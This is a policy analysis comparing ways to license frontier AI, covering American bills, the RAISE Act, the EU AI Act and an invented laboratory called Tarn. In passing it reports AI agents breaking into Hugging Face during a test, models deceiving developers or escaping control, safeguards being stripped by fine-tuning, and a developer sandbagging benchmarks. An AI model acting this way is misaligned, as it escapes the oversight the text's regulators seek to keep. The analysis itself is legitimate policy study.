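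Estimates of the gap in hacking ability are similar or slightly longer. AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6 to 7 months, based on a newer model, GLM-5.3.

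Attacks using open models also cost less. At advertised prices, one full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2.

Some evidence suggests a wider gap. CAISI, the US government's testing body, found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test that CAISI wrote itself so that no developer could have trained on the answers. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may degrade them. AISI does not assume that open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April that made unusually large jumps in hacking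 ability.

Even if the true average is eight months, a similar model would usually become available elsewhere less than a year after a refusal to allow publication. A delay is still useful. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the strongest closed models to fix their systems before attackers get an equivalent without safeguards. A refusal does the most good when the model is far ahead of everything already public.

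A national license cannot create that delay on its own. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes the excitement over Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June, when the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were still in force. The American government could restrict Anthropic but not Z.ai. It could bar American cloud companies from hosting a foreign model, but people could still download it. China's proposed licenses could slow such releases if Beijing used them that way, though the ministry says it wants to encourage open source.

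Refusing publication also has drawbacks. AISI notes that organizations can run open models without sending data to the developer, adapt them, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, needs the weights. According to The Business Times, Chinese startups have won users partly because their open models are cheaper and easier to customize. A strict American rule could therefore win them more users.

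A licensing law could balance these considerations by basing decisions on what a model adds to the abilities already available in open models. An American developer could then publish a model that was no more dangerous than GLM-5.3. But if each release could be slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of small increases could add up to a large one. The law should therefore also set fixed limits on the worst abilities, such as serious help with biological weapons, that apply regardless of what foreign developers have published.

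### Who answers for a changed model

Suppose Tarn publishes a licensed model, and Pell, the invented 40-person company, cheaply fine-tunes it to remove its refusals. A third company puts Pell's version online, and one of its customers uses it in a cyberattack.

Under the amended RAISE Act, Tarn is the only frontier developer in the chain. To qualify, a developer must itself use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the law does not cover companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them. A large developer can still argue in court that someone else was responsible for the harm.

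The 2025 version was more specific about blame. It counted harm caused by another person against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. It also let a developer pass on its duties by transferring full intellectual property rights in a model and keeping none. An ordinary open release would not have passed on those duties, because the developer still owns the model and only permits others to use it.

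A licensing law should assign responsibility according to what each company could have controlled:

- The publisher should answer for any dangerous ability that testers could have drawn out with a modest amount of further training, including by removing refusals.
- A company that modifies the model should answer for abilities it adds, such as by training on data about viruses. Counting its compute would miss cheap changes of this kind.
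- A company that hosts models or offers them for download should have to remove a version once the regulator lists it as dangerous.

The duty on hosts would let the regulator keep a model away from casual users after a bad release, though a determined attacker would already have a copy.

Under these rules, Tarn would be responsible for the missing refusals, and Pell would be responsible only if its version could do something dangerous that Tarn's model could not.

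### Universities that train their own models

A threshold of 10^26 operations exempts almost every university in practice, because few could afford such a large training run. If they did train such a model, the usual revenue test would treat many private universities as large companies, because they earn well over $500 million a year, much of it from hospitals and tuition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that California's SB 53 has no broad explicit exemption for universities.

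The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act exempted accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they were doing academic research. The 2026 version keeps that limit but applies only to institutions "in New York State", a restriction that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* omits from its summary. Read literally, the Act exempts a model from Columbia University but not one from Princeton that people use in New York. Neither version defines academic research.

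The EU AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, whatever type of institution develops them. A company's laboratory can qualify, and a university loses the exemption if it starts selling the model. This is fairer than exempting by type of institution, but a model's purpose can change after training, so a licensing law with such an exemption should require a new decision before the model is used for anything else.

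Neither kind of exemption should remove the security conditions. A thief gains as much from a university's frontier model as from a company's.

### Research on other developers' models

Far more academics study models that someone else trained. The RAISE Act hardly affects these academics, because fine-tuning takes little compute and giving outsiders access for evaluation does not count as deployment.

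A strict licensing law could unintentionally harm academic developers. If it required a new license for every change that weakens a safeguard, it would cover a graduate student who removes a model's refusals to find out how easy that is. Regulators learn whether safeguards work from this kind of research. The law could exempt it as long as the researchers keep the modified weights secure and do not offer the model to anyone else. If the regulator refuses to let a developer publish a model, it should consider requiring the developer to give qualified researchers controlled access. Otherwise, outside study of the most dangerous models will depend on the developers' goodwill.

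### Public computing centers

Some researchers use government-funded computers. In New York, the nonprofit consortium Empire AI builds and manages a state-owned research and computing center in Buffalo, under the law in New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024). In California, SB 53 provides for a public cloud called CalCompute.

The RAISE Act exempts the Empire AI consortium and its institute completely, but exempts universities only to the extent that they are doing academic research. The Act would not apply to the institute even if it trained a frontier model for commercial use. A company that trained its own model on the same machines would still be subject to the Act, because the exemption does not extend to users.

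A compute license needs the same separation. A public center large enough for frontier training should have to secure its machines and verify its large users like any other provider. Otherwise a developer trying to avoid scrutiny would have good reason to seek computing time there.

### How a company could work through a university

Suppose Tarn pays a New York university $340 million to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Tarn's engineers join the project as visiting researchers. The university publishes papers about the model, keeps the right to use it in teaching and gives Tarn an exclusive license to sell it. If a licensing law copied New York's exemption, the university would claim it needed no license because it was doing research, and Tarn would claim it had not trained anything.

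The regulator could reply with three arguments from the RAISE Act's wording. The Act's definition of a person includes a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert", so Tarn and the university might count as one developer. Tarn might also have "initiated" the training by paying for it. The exemption covers the university only to the extent that the work is academic. A court could accept any of these arguments, but perhaps only long after the model went on sale.

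The 2025 clause on transferred rights would not have solved the problem either, because it moved the duties to the buyer only if the seller kept no rights, and the university kept the right to teach with the model. The 2026 amendments dropped the clause, but a large developer must renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes.

No developer seems to have used a university in this way, but companies and universities sometimes share an interest in weaker rules. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, reported that a group with members from both probably spent $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against the RAISE Act. This was ordinary lobbying on a small budget, but it is a reason not to assume that a university will police its corporate partners.

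An exemption from licensing should end, before training if possible, when any of these things happens:

- A company pays for more than a set share of the computing power, such as a quarter.
- A company gets the weights, or rights to the model that the public does not have.
- The university publishes the weights or offers the model as a service.

The limit on company funding would catch some honest projects, because universities often rely on computing power that cloud companies donate. If the limit applied only to runs above the compute threshold, it would affect few projects, and those could apply for a license.

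## Two draft laws that regulate developers, models and compute together

A drafter who uses several kinds of license has to fit them together, because a university that is exempt from a model license may still need a compute license for its data center. Two American draft laws from 2024, neither of which Congress passed, each tried to cover chips, data centers, developers and models in a single law. The first would have required a permit at nearly every step toward releasing a model, while the second would have let developers go ahead unless the government objected.

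### Four tiers and four permits

The Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, released the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2024 as model legislation, a complete bill for members of Congress to adapt. The bill had no sponsor at its release, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. The center's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with power over permits, hardware and emergencies.

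Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, a post on his AI newsletter, went through the bill clause by clause. It sorts AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | What places a system in it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | No abilities likely to pose major security risks; at first, less than 10^24 operations in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium concern | A small chance of gaining such an ability; at first, 10^24 operations or more, unless a higher tier applies | Register a training plan and test the system every month |
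| High concern | At least one such ability, or abilities at or very near the frontier | Get permits |
| Extremely high concern | The agency would decide within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

Compute determines only whether a system leaves the lowest tier, and its abilities determine its tier after that. A developer in the medium tier registers its name, the maximum compute, and the system's purpose, expected benchmark scores and training location. If the system scores 80 percent on any of several listed benchmarks in a monthly test, the developer must stop training and report to the agency, because the system now counts as high concern.

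This sequence is sensible because the developer starts under light duties based on compute and needs permits only if test results justify them. But the permit process could begin in the middle of an expensive training run.

Mowshowitz thought a threshold of 10^24 operations was too low. It would cover DeepSeek-V3 and many less capable models. But it would also cover Pell's small distilled model, which is good at finding software flaws but falls below thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26. Monthly tests would reveal this ability only if the benchmarks include hacking.

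A high-concern system needs four narrow permits. The hardware permit covers a particular collection of machines, so a substantial addition requires a new application. The training permit covers one system with the features its developer declared. The weights permit covers possession of one set of weights, and the deployment permit covers one final version for a stated group of users. Systems that already exist when the law takes effect are exempt.

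| Permit | What the agency would assess |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Customer checks, cybersecurity and protection against physical theft |
| Training | The intended abilities and why they are safe, a theory that predicts how they will develop, a plan to halt if the predictions fail, a compute budget, and protection against the model escaping |
| Weights | Knowledge of who the customers are, protection against theft, limits on access by anyone without a permit, and how dangerous the weights are |
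| Deployment | Evidence that the model reliably behaves as intended, ways to trace and shut it down, control over later modifications, and the danger of weapons, hacking or self-replication |

Applicants would also earn credit for liability insurance, a plan to detect incidents, a record of correctly forecasting AI abilities, and their resources and reputation. The agency could require outside audits, attempted break-ins by testers, limits on computing power or insurance. The bill lets the agency set the scoring rules and the passing score, so meeting a fixed list of conditions would not guarantee approval.

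Developers of specialized systems, such as self-driving cars, weather forecasting, search engines, tools for finding mineral deposits and image generators, could use a form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz objected that a system's abilities should matter more than its purpose. Jules Robins, a reader who answered his request for other opinions of the bill, similarly argued that a model built to forecast supply and demand might do best by learning to forecast much of the world, which would give it broader abilities than its narrow purpose suggests.

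Three randomly chosen human officials, called "AI judges", would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. A rejected applicant could appeal to a permanent board, which could reconsider the case from the beginning, and then to court. The agency would also track high-performance AI hardware, but Mowshowitz wanted a clearer definition of which chips that meant.

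### Open weights and emergencies under the model law

The bill forbids automatic decisions on open-weight models. The agency must weigh the risk that nobody can withdraw a published model against the benefits of open development.

Mowshowitz found this unworkable. He counted eight considerations in the deployment rubric and concluded that an open model would fail five of them because its publisher no longer controls it. The weights permit also conflicts with open release, because one of its criteria is keeping the weights from people without permits. The agency would have to ignore its own rubrics to approve a high-concern open model, so legislators who want to allow some such releases would need a separate standard for them.

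The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency the government could suspend permits, stop work on frontier AI, restrict hardware, seize weights or impose a general moratorium. Mowshowitz defended this by arguing that a president would act in a real emergency with or without a law. The Commerce Department's use of an export law against Anthropic in June 2026 supports his argument. But a year is a long time for such broad powers, and emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would lapse much sooner.

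The rulemaking section also cites "Section 11" for the emergency powers, which are in section 16. Section 11 covers appeals, according to Mowshowitz's summary. A drafter who copies the bill should correct the reference.

### What critics said about it

Mowshowitz supported the bill's main ideas and thought its drafters understood the problem. His chief worry was that an agency with discretion to score reputation could refuse a permit to a newcomer or to someone officials dislike, and that an applicant would have spent heavily before learning whether its score was high enough. But he also thought that companies with good lawyers can get around fixed rules, so rules that leave no room for judgment have to be stricter for everyone.

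A legislature can reduce this problem by turning some of the rubrics into requirements. The agency can check whether a data center meets a published security standard and whether an applicant has insurance. It is harder to write a pass mark for a theory of how abilities will develop, so the agency would still have to use its judgment there.

Robins also thought the appeals favored the wrong side. A company gets several chances to overturn a refusal, while the worse mistake may be to grant a permit for a dangerous model. He noted that the bill partly remedies this by giving a second official legal standing to object when the head of the agency is not cautious enough, but that confidentiality rules could hinder that official.

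Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a critic of regulation, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it would let the government forbid speech in advance. Mowshowitz dismissed this as the kind of thing Cato always says, which doesn't answer the objection. American courts have treated some computer code as speech, but it is unsettled how far that protects a model's weights or outputs. Any license that covers publishing weights is likely to face the same challenge.

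Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read. He pointed to a section that would limit checks by Congress and the courts. When Congress strikes down an agency's rule, the agency normally cannot issue one that is substantially the same. Under the bill, a new rule would count as different if it changed one important threshold or penalty by 20 percent. If Congress rejected a threshold of 10^25 operations, the agency could reissue the rule at 1.2 × 10^25. Even Mowshowitz wanted that clause removed.

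He gave the bill to someone who works on political causes outside AI. That person praised the drafting but thought creating a new agency instead of using an existing one was a serious mistake. A reader of *RTFB* on LessWrong complained that the bill seemed to treat America as the only country with real computers.

The group's next version, the Responsible AI Act (Center for AI Policy, 2025), was narrower and would exempt developers spending less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors would have to confirm a developer's safeguards before the government issued a deployment permit, and a new office could demand more safeguards. Data centers would have to meet minimum standards for security and customer checks. The emergency section would provide compensation for innocent parties.

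### The Senate's notice and review

Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act on December 19, 2024, with four other senators, including members of both parties and an independent. It lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), the Center for AI Policy praised the bill for improving security with little or no harm to innovation, although it was much weaker than the group's own bill.

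The text in AGORA covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, are either broadly capable or designed for work related to biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or hacking, and are "accessible to users in the United States".

The last condition could undermine the bill's aim of reviewing models before release, because a model that nobody outside the company can use may not yet be accessible to anyone. Read literally, the bill would cover a new model only after its release. A court would probably avoid that result, perhaps by counting employees as users or by reading "is accessible" as "will be accessible". A drafter should write "will be accessible".

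The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by an Under Secretary. The process before a release has these steps:

1. The developer tests its model with an evaluation that the office designed.
2. It sends the results to the Under Secretary with a written notice.
3. The Under Secretary may start a review, which must end within 90 days of accepting the notice.
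4. If the safeguards are not good enough, the Under Secretary may prohibit the release, and must explain why.
5. The developer may request a second review, which the office must complete within 90 days, or ask the Commerce Secretary to look at the decision, also within 90 days.

In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, the sponsors called the evaluation a "take-home test" and promised "a presumption of approval". They compared the process with CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. The bill doesn't state this presumption, but it has much the same effect because a developer can release a model unless the Under Secretary prohibits it.

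The bill would not create a license in the strict sense. The developer must produce test results, but the government can stop it only after deciding that the risks are "insufficiently mitigated." The bill also doesn't explicitly require the developer to wait for the 90 days to end, so a developer could argue that it may release the model the day after sending its notice. The Commerce Secretary could fix this by regulation, since the bill allows rules on timing, but a waiting period is too important to leave out of the statute.

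The process could also take longer than 90 days, because the period begins when the Under Secretary accepts the notice and the bill sets no deadline for accepting it. The bill doesn't specify whether an official who misses the 90-day deadline can still prohibit the release.

The office could test only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. This limit gives officials less room to block a model because they dislike its politics, and it makes the tests easier to design. But the office couldn't test whether a model deceives its developers or escapes their control, unless that also posed one of the five risks. A later bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have the Energy Department evaluate models trained with more than 10^26 operations for loss of control and scheming as well.

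The office would measure a model's danger against what a person could do without any covered model. A company could therefore fail the test even if its model were no more dangerous than one already on sale, which would disadvantage the new entrants the bill is supposed to protect. But the baseline would include everything people can do with models trained on fewer than 10^26 operations, which apparently include all the Chinese models released by October 2026, so the test would become easier to pass as those models improved.

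For compute, the bill would require owners of data centers that can perform 10^20 operations a second to report their names and the centers' locations. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud providers would have to check their foreign customers, recording each customer's name, internet address, place of use and owners, and report transactions that might endanger national security.

Those checks don't cover some of the customers the sponsors worried about. The bill treats any company organized under American law as a "United States person", so a Chinese company could buy chips through a Delaware subsidiary without a check. The checks also don't apply to anyone physically in the United States.

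A person who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Other violations would bring fines of up to $1 million a day. A developer that never sent a notice would face the fines but not prison, because the Under Secretary would never have prohibited its model. This gives a reckless developer a reason not to send one. The earlier bill had the same fault. Mowshowitz pointed out that under it, training after a refusal would be a felony, while using or improving a frontier model without ever asking permission would be a misdemeanor.

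### The two texts compared

| Question | Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What needs permission? | Hardware, training, possession of weights and deployment | Nothing, but the government can prohibit a release |
| Who applies? | Apparently whoever takes each step, including a data center operator | The developer sends a notice and test results |
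| What is the trigger? | Dangerous or near-frontier abilities, with monthly tests from 10^24 operations | More than 10^26 operations, plus broad abilities or a design for certain dangerous fields |
| What is the time limit? | 60 days for each application | 90 days, if the government chooses to review |
| What happens if the regulator does nothing? | The developer still has no permit | The developer can release the model |
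| What is the remedy? | Refusal, conditions, emergency orders, and prison for knowing violations | Prohibition, court orders, fines, and prison for releasing a prohibited model |

The difference in the row on inaction matters most when the office is short of staff, because a shortage would stop developers under the first bill and let every model through under the second. The Senate bill would authorize $50 million and let the Under Secretary hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. The earlier bill would let the agency hire faster and pay up to 150 percent of normal salaries in many posts, but it would bar senior officials from owning AI stocks or having worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. Those restrictions protect against capture but exclude many of the people who know how to judge an application.

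### One developer under both laws

Suppose Tarn, the invented laboratory, buys 25,000 H100 chips, puts them in one building and trains a general-purpose model for 120 days. At half the chips' peak speed, the run uses about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Tarn expects the model to match the leading ones. It uses the finished model in its own research for two months, then offers it to customers through a website. Later it gives the model a tool for controlling a web browser, and finally it publishes the weights.

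| Step | Under the model law | Under the Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the chips | Hardware permit | No check, because Tarn is American, and no report, because the site has a quarter of the required capacity |
| Starts training | Training permit | No notice; security and testing standards probably apply |
| Stores the weights | Weights permit | The same standards |
| Uses the model internally | Probably needs a permit, because unpermitted use is an offense | No review |
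| Offers it to customers | Deployment permit | Test results, notice and perhaps a review |
| Adds the browser tool | New training permit if Tarn had not declared it, and perhaps a new deployment permit | Unclear |
| Publishes the weights | New deployment permit, which the rubrics would almost rule out | Publication is a deployment, but the bill doesn't specify whether a model already on sale needs a second notice |

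The model law would have the agency review some of the same things for several permits. For three of Tarn's four permits, the agency would assess how well Tarn protects its systems against intruders or thieves, and for all four it may consider Tarn's reputation. Since a new, randomly chosen panel decides each application, one panel could accept the security of Tarn's building and another could reject it a few weeks later. If Tarn applied for each permit only after receiving the previous one, it could wait 240 days in total.

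Tarn would be worse off if it began in the medium tier and its model scored 80 percent on a benchmark halfway through the run. Training would stop, and the panel would have 60 days to decide. At the $2 an hour used earlier for renting an H100, leaving 25,000 chips idle for 60 days would cost $72 million. To avoid this, Tarn might make its model underperform on the tests. The bill would make intentional sabotage of a benchmark a misdemeanor, though Mowshowitz thought it should be a felony. Tarn should instead apply for a training permit at the start, and the law could encourage that by letting developers opt into the high tier before they know what their models can do.

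Mowshowitz also could not tell which small changes would count as a new "feature" and so might require another permit. According to the answer he got from Gemini, Google's AI model, a new button on the screen might require one but a gain in speed or efficiency might not, although the gain is more relevant to safety.

The Senate bill duplicates few checks but leaves many gaps. The office would first hear of Tarn when the model was ready for sale, unless it had already collected reports on Tarn's security. If Tarn never sent a notice, no chip seller or cloud provider would have to tell the office that an American company had enough hardware to train a covered model. A data center's report wouldn't help either, because it lists the building's owner but not its customers.

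The bill leaves a larger gap for internal use. It defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so Tarn's two months of private use would not require notice. Nor would a test like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The model law at least has applicants explain how they will keep a model from escaping during training.

The Senate bill also gives the government no way to act on a danger discovered after release. A review starts only when a developer sends a notice or challenges a prohibition. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. If researchers did the same with Tarn's model four months after its release, the Under Secretary could not open a new review, and the government would have to look for another law to act under.

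### Giving each check to one license

A drafter should keep a repeated check when the evidence comes from an independent source, such as a cloud provider's record of computing power that can be compared with the developer's own figure. The drafter should remove checks that make the same applicant send the same documents to the same office, because having one agency read a security plan three times adds little except the chance of contradictory answers.

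| Question | License that should settle it | When another reviewer may reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the building secure? | Compute | After a break-in or a change to the site |
| Are the company and its managers competent and honest? | Firm | After a serious incident or a change of control |
| What can the model do, and do its safeguards work? | Model | After a material update or new test results |
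| How much compute did the run take? | Model, checked against the provider's records | When the figures disagree |

Under this arrangement, the reviewer of Tarn's model would rely on its building's approval. A developer that rents its machines would have to show that the site's license covers storing frontier weights, but it would not have to prove that the site, which it doesn't control, is secure.

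To find gaps, a drafter can go through each step in Tarn's project and ask how the regulator would learn about it if Tarn kept quiet. Under the Senate bill, nobody else has to report a large American training run. Requiring chip sellers and cloud providers to report customers of any nationality with enough capacity to train a covered model would close that gap without adding another permit.

The triggers should also match, since the Senate bill covers Tarn's model but not the building where Tarn trained it. Tarn should be able to file its plans for the building, the company and the first training run on the same day, with a single deadline for all three. The regulator could still approve the building but refuse the run, since Tarn may have other uses for its chips.

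## What follows from a breach under each choice

When a developer breaks the rules, a regulator can take away only what it granted. Withdrawing a developer license ends all of the company's frontier work, while withdrawing a model license stops one model. Under a compute license, the regulator can cut off computing power. The choice of license also affects who notices the breach and who else the penalty harms.

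Suppose Tarn, the invented laboratory, has permission to train a model with up to 2 × 10^26 operations. It rents 50,000 H100 chips, which reach that total in about 94 days at half their peak speed. The model is still improving, so Tarn's managers let the run continue for another 37 days and finish at 2.8 × 10^26 operations, 40 percent over the limit. At $2 an hour for each chip, the extra training costs about $90 million. Tarn then uses the model to write code and run experiments inside the company, without telling the regulator.

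### Under a firm license

Examiners who supervise the whole company could find both parts of the breach, because they can read the training logs and see which models the staff use. A permanent team at Tarn might notice within days, while examiners who visit quarterly might take three months, though an employee might tell them sooner.

Regulators should not rely on Tarn to report the breach. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but the U.S. House of Representatives text limits that term to stolen or altered weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. Training past an approved limit would not count. A licensing law should require the developer to notify the regulator before exceeding an approved limit.

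Even mandatory reports can leave gaps. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission did not send the two companies specific questions until nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

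If the license requires Tarn to obey stop orders, examiners could order it to stop using the model the same day they find the breach. Revoking the license would take much longer, since a company facing closure would expect a hearing and an appeal. Revocation would also stop everything Tarn does with frontier models, including the services its customers pay for.

Tarn's owners might respond by selling the weights to a new company that hires the same staff, or by moving the laboratory to a foreign subsidiary. To prevent this, a firm license should bind affiliates and successors wherever they work and forbid transferring frontier weights to anyone without a license.

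### When a company is too important to close

Revocation is a believable threat against Tarn, which has few customers. It is much less believable against a company that serves more than a billion users or supplies models that government departments rely on. Other developers would not have enough spare chips to take on those users at short notice, and the government deciding on revocation might lose its own tools. The company's managers would know this and could treat the license as permanent. The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 involved only two models, and the government reversed it within three weeks.

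American regulators learned from accounting that punishing a firm can destroy it. Arthur Andersen was one of five firms that audited most large American companies. After a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, it gave up auditing public companies, and almost all of its roughly 28,000 American employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. That year the Justice Department chose not to prosecute KPMG, one of the four remaining firms, over illegal tax shelters, and accepted $456 million and an outside monitor instead.

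A regulator that can't close a company can still limit its growth. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank Wells Fargo, whose employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' consent, from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. Customers kept their accounts, and the limit lasted until June 2025. A frontier regulator could similarly forbid any training run larger than the last approved one while existing services continue. This would probably hurt an AI developer more than a bank, because its models go out of date within months. A seven-year limit would push the company off the frontier, so the order should state what the company must fix for the limit to be lifted.

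The regulator can also remove managers. In January 2020 the federal agency that supervises national banks fined John Stumpf, Wells Fargo's former chief executive, $17.5 million and banned him from banking for life. Customers lose nothing from such a ban, and the manager can't escape it by moving to a new company. But Stumpf's ban came more than three years after he resigned, and it can be hard to prove who decided what. If a named executive has to sign the compute limit for each run, the regulator will know whom to hold responsible if a run exceeds it.

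A drafter can make a firm-level license easier to enforce by dividing it into separate permissions to train models, use them internally and serve customers. The regulator could then suspend Tarn's training for six months without interrupting service to its customers.

### Under a model license

The regulator would learn of the overrun from Tarn's own reports, unless a provider or an employee contacted it. If the license requires a final report when the run ends, the regulator should telephone Tarn if none arrives in the days after day 94. Without that requirement, the regulator might hear nothing until Tarn applied to release the model, which it might never do.

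The regulator could then act quickly, because it would have to show only that the run exceeded the limit, not that the model is dangerous. The order would stop one model that no customer has used, so it would harm almost no one outside the company. That makes the sanction a credible threat even to the largest company.

But it would not address the firm's conduct. The managers who ignored the limit would still be in charge of the laboratory and could start the next licensed run the following week. Tarn would also keep whatever the model had produced during internal use, such as better training code or data for a smaller model.

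An order to delete the weights would take back some of this. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had developed from users' photos without proper consent. An AI regulator could make Tarn go back to the last checkpoint within the limit and delete everything trained or generated after it. Inspectors would need access to Tarn's machines to confirm the deletion. Even then, the staff would remember what they had learned.

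Tarn could also claim that it had only been testing the model. Europeans are already having this argument about the AI Act, which exempts some purely internal uses. But Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, argues that a model generally counts as on the market once its developer has built it into an AI system, even one for internal use.

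A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a narrower position. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act will apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers contest even that. On the official's reading, Tarn might avoid the Act for as long as the model stayed inside the company and Tarn could pass off its work as testing. A licensing law should therefore define internal use by what the model does, for example by covering any model whose output goes into the company's products, research or later training runs.

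### The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure of any current American bill for stopping a model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, or its deployment or internal use, if the work presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Like Anthropic's draft, the bill sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

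1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Until a final order replaces it, courts can hear only claims that the law itself is unconstitutional.
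4. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it after making new findings.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

The order can apply to only part of the work, such as certain users or purposes, so the Secretary could stop Tarn's internal use of a model without cutting off customers. The order must also state what the developer has to do to get it lifted.

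But the Secretary could not use this power just because Tarn trained past a limit. He would need evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and Tarn would hold most of it. Under a license, the overrun itself would be enough. The power would also be harder to use against a careless company than against a dangerous model, because each order has to name the models it covers, and the developer could keep working on all the others.

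To guard against evasion, the bill would make an order binding on the developer's affiliates and successors, and on anyone who knows about the order and helps the developer break it. That would probably include a cloud provider that kept running a suspended model after learning of the order. The order would also cover altered versions of the model, including fine-tuned, compressed or merged ones, and any model the developer later trains in substantial part on the original model's outputs.

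The clause on outputs applies only to models developed after the developer receives the order. If Tarn had already used two months of internal access to train a smaller model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the order would not cover that model. The Secretary could not name it separately either, because it would not be a frontier model. A drafter should copy the clause but start its coverage on the date of the breach.

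The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to restrict it on another ground, such as espionage. Anthropic's draft bill has a similar clause, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, but it requires a court order, which would probably make the process slower in an emergency.

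### Under a compute license

Tarn's cloud provider would know from its bills how many chips Tarn used and for how long. If Tarn had to tell the provider its approved limit, the provider could watch for an overrun, though not precisely. At full speed, 50,000 chips would pass 2 × 10^26 operations in 47 days, so an alarm based on peak speed would go off when Tarn was halfway to its limit. A provider that measured actual speed would see the total pass the limit on day 94. If the law accepted estimates within 30 percent, the breach would be certain only on day 122, nine days before the run ended. Tarn's overrun of 40 percent is therefore not far above the smallest that a provider could reliably prove.

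The provider would probably miss the internal use. But a compute license allows the quickest response to the overrun, because the provider could cut off Tarn within hours without Tarn's cooperation. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could also disable a model that behaves like a computer worm. But Tarn pays about $2.4 million a day for its chips, so the provider has a reason to wait for a formal order. The law should require the provider to act when the regulator tells it to, and protect it from a lawsuit by Tarn.

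The harm to bystanders depends on who loses service. Cutting off Tarn would also stop any licensed models it runs for customers in the same data centers. If the regulator instead revoked the cloud provider's license for failing to report the overrun, every other customer would lose its computing power, perhaps including hospitals, banks and competing AI developers. A regulator would be very unlikely to do that to one of the largest cloud companies, but it could fine the company or bar it from taking new frontier customers.

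A developer such as Google, which runs its own data centers, would hold the compute license itself, so no outside provider could switch off its chips. If the regulator closed one of those data centers, it might also shut down a search engine or an email service.

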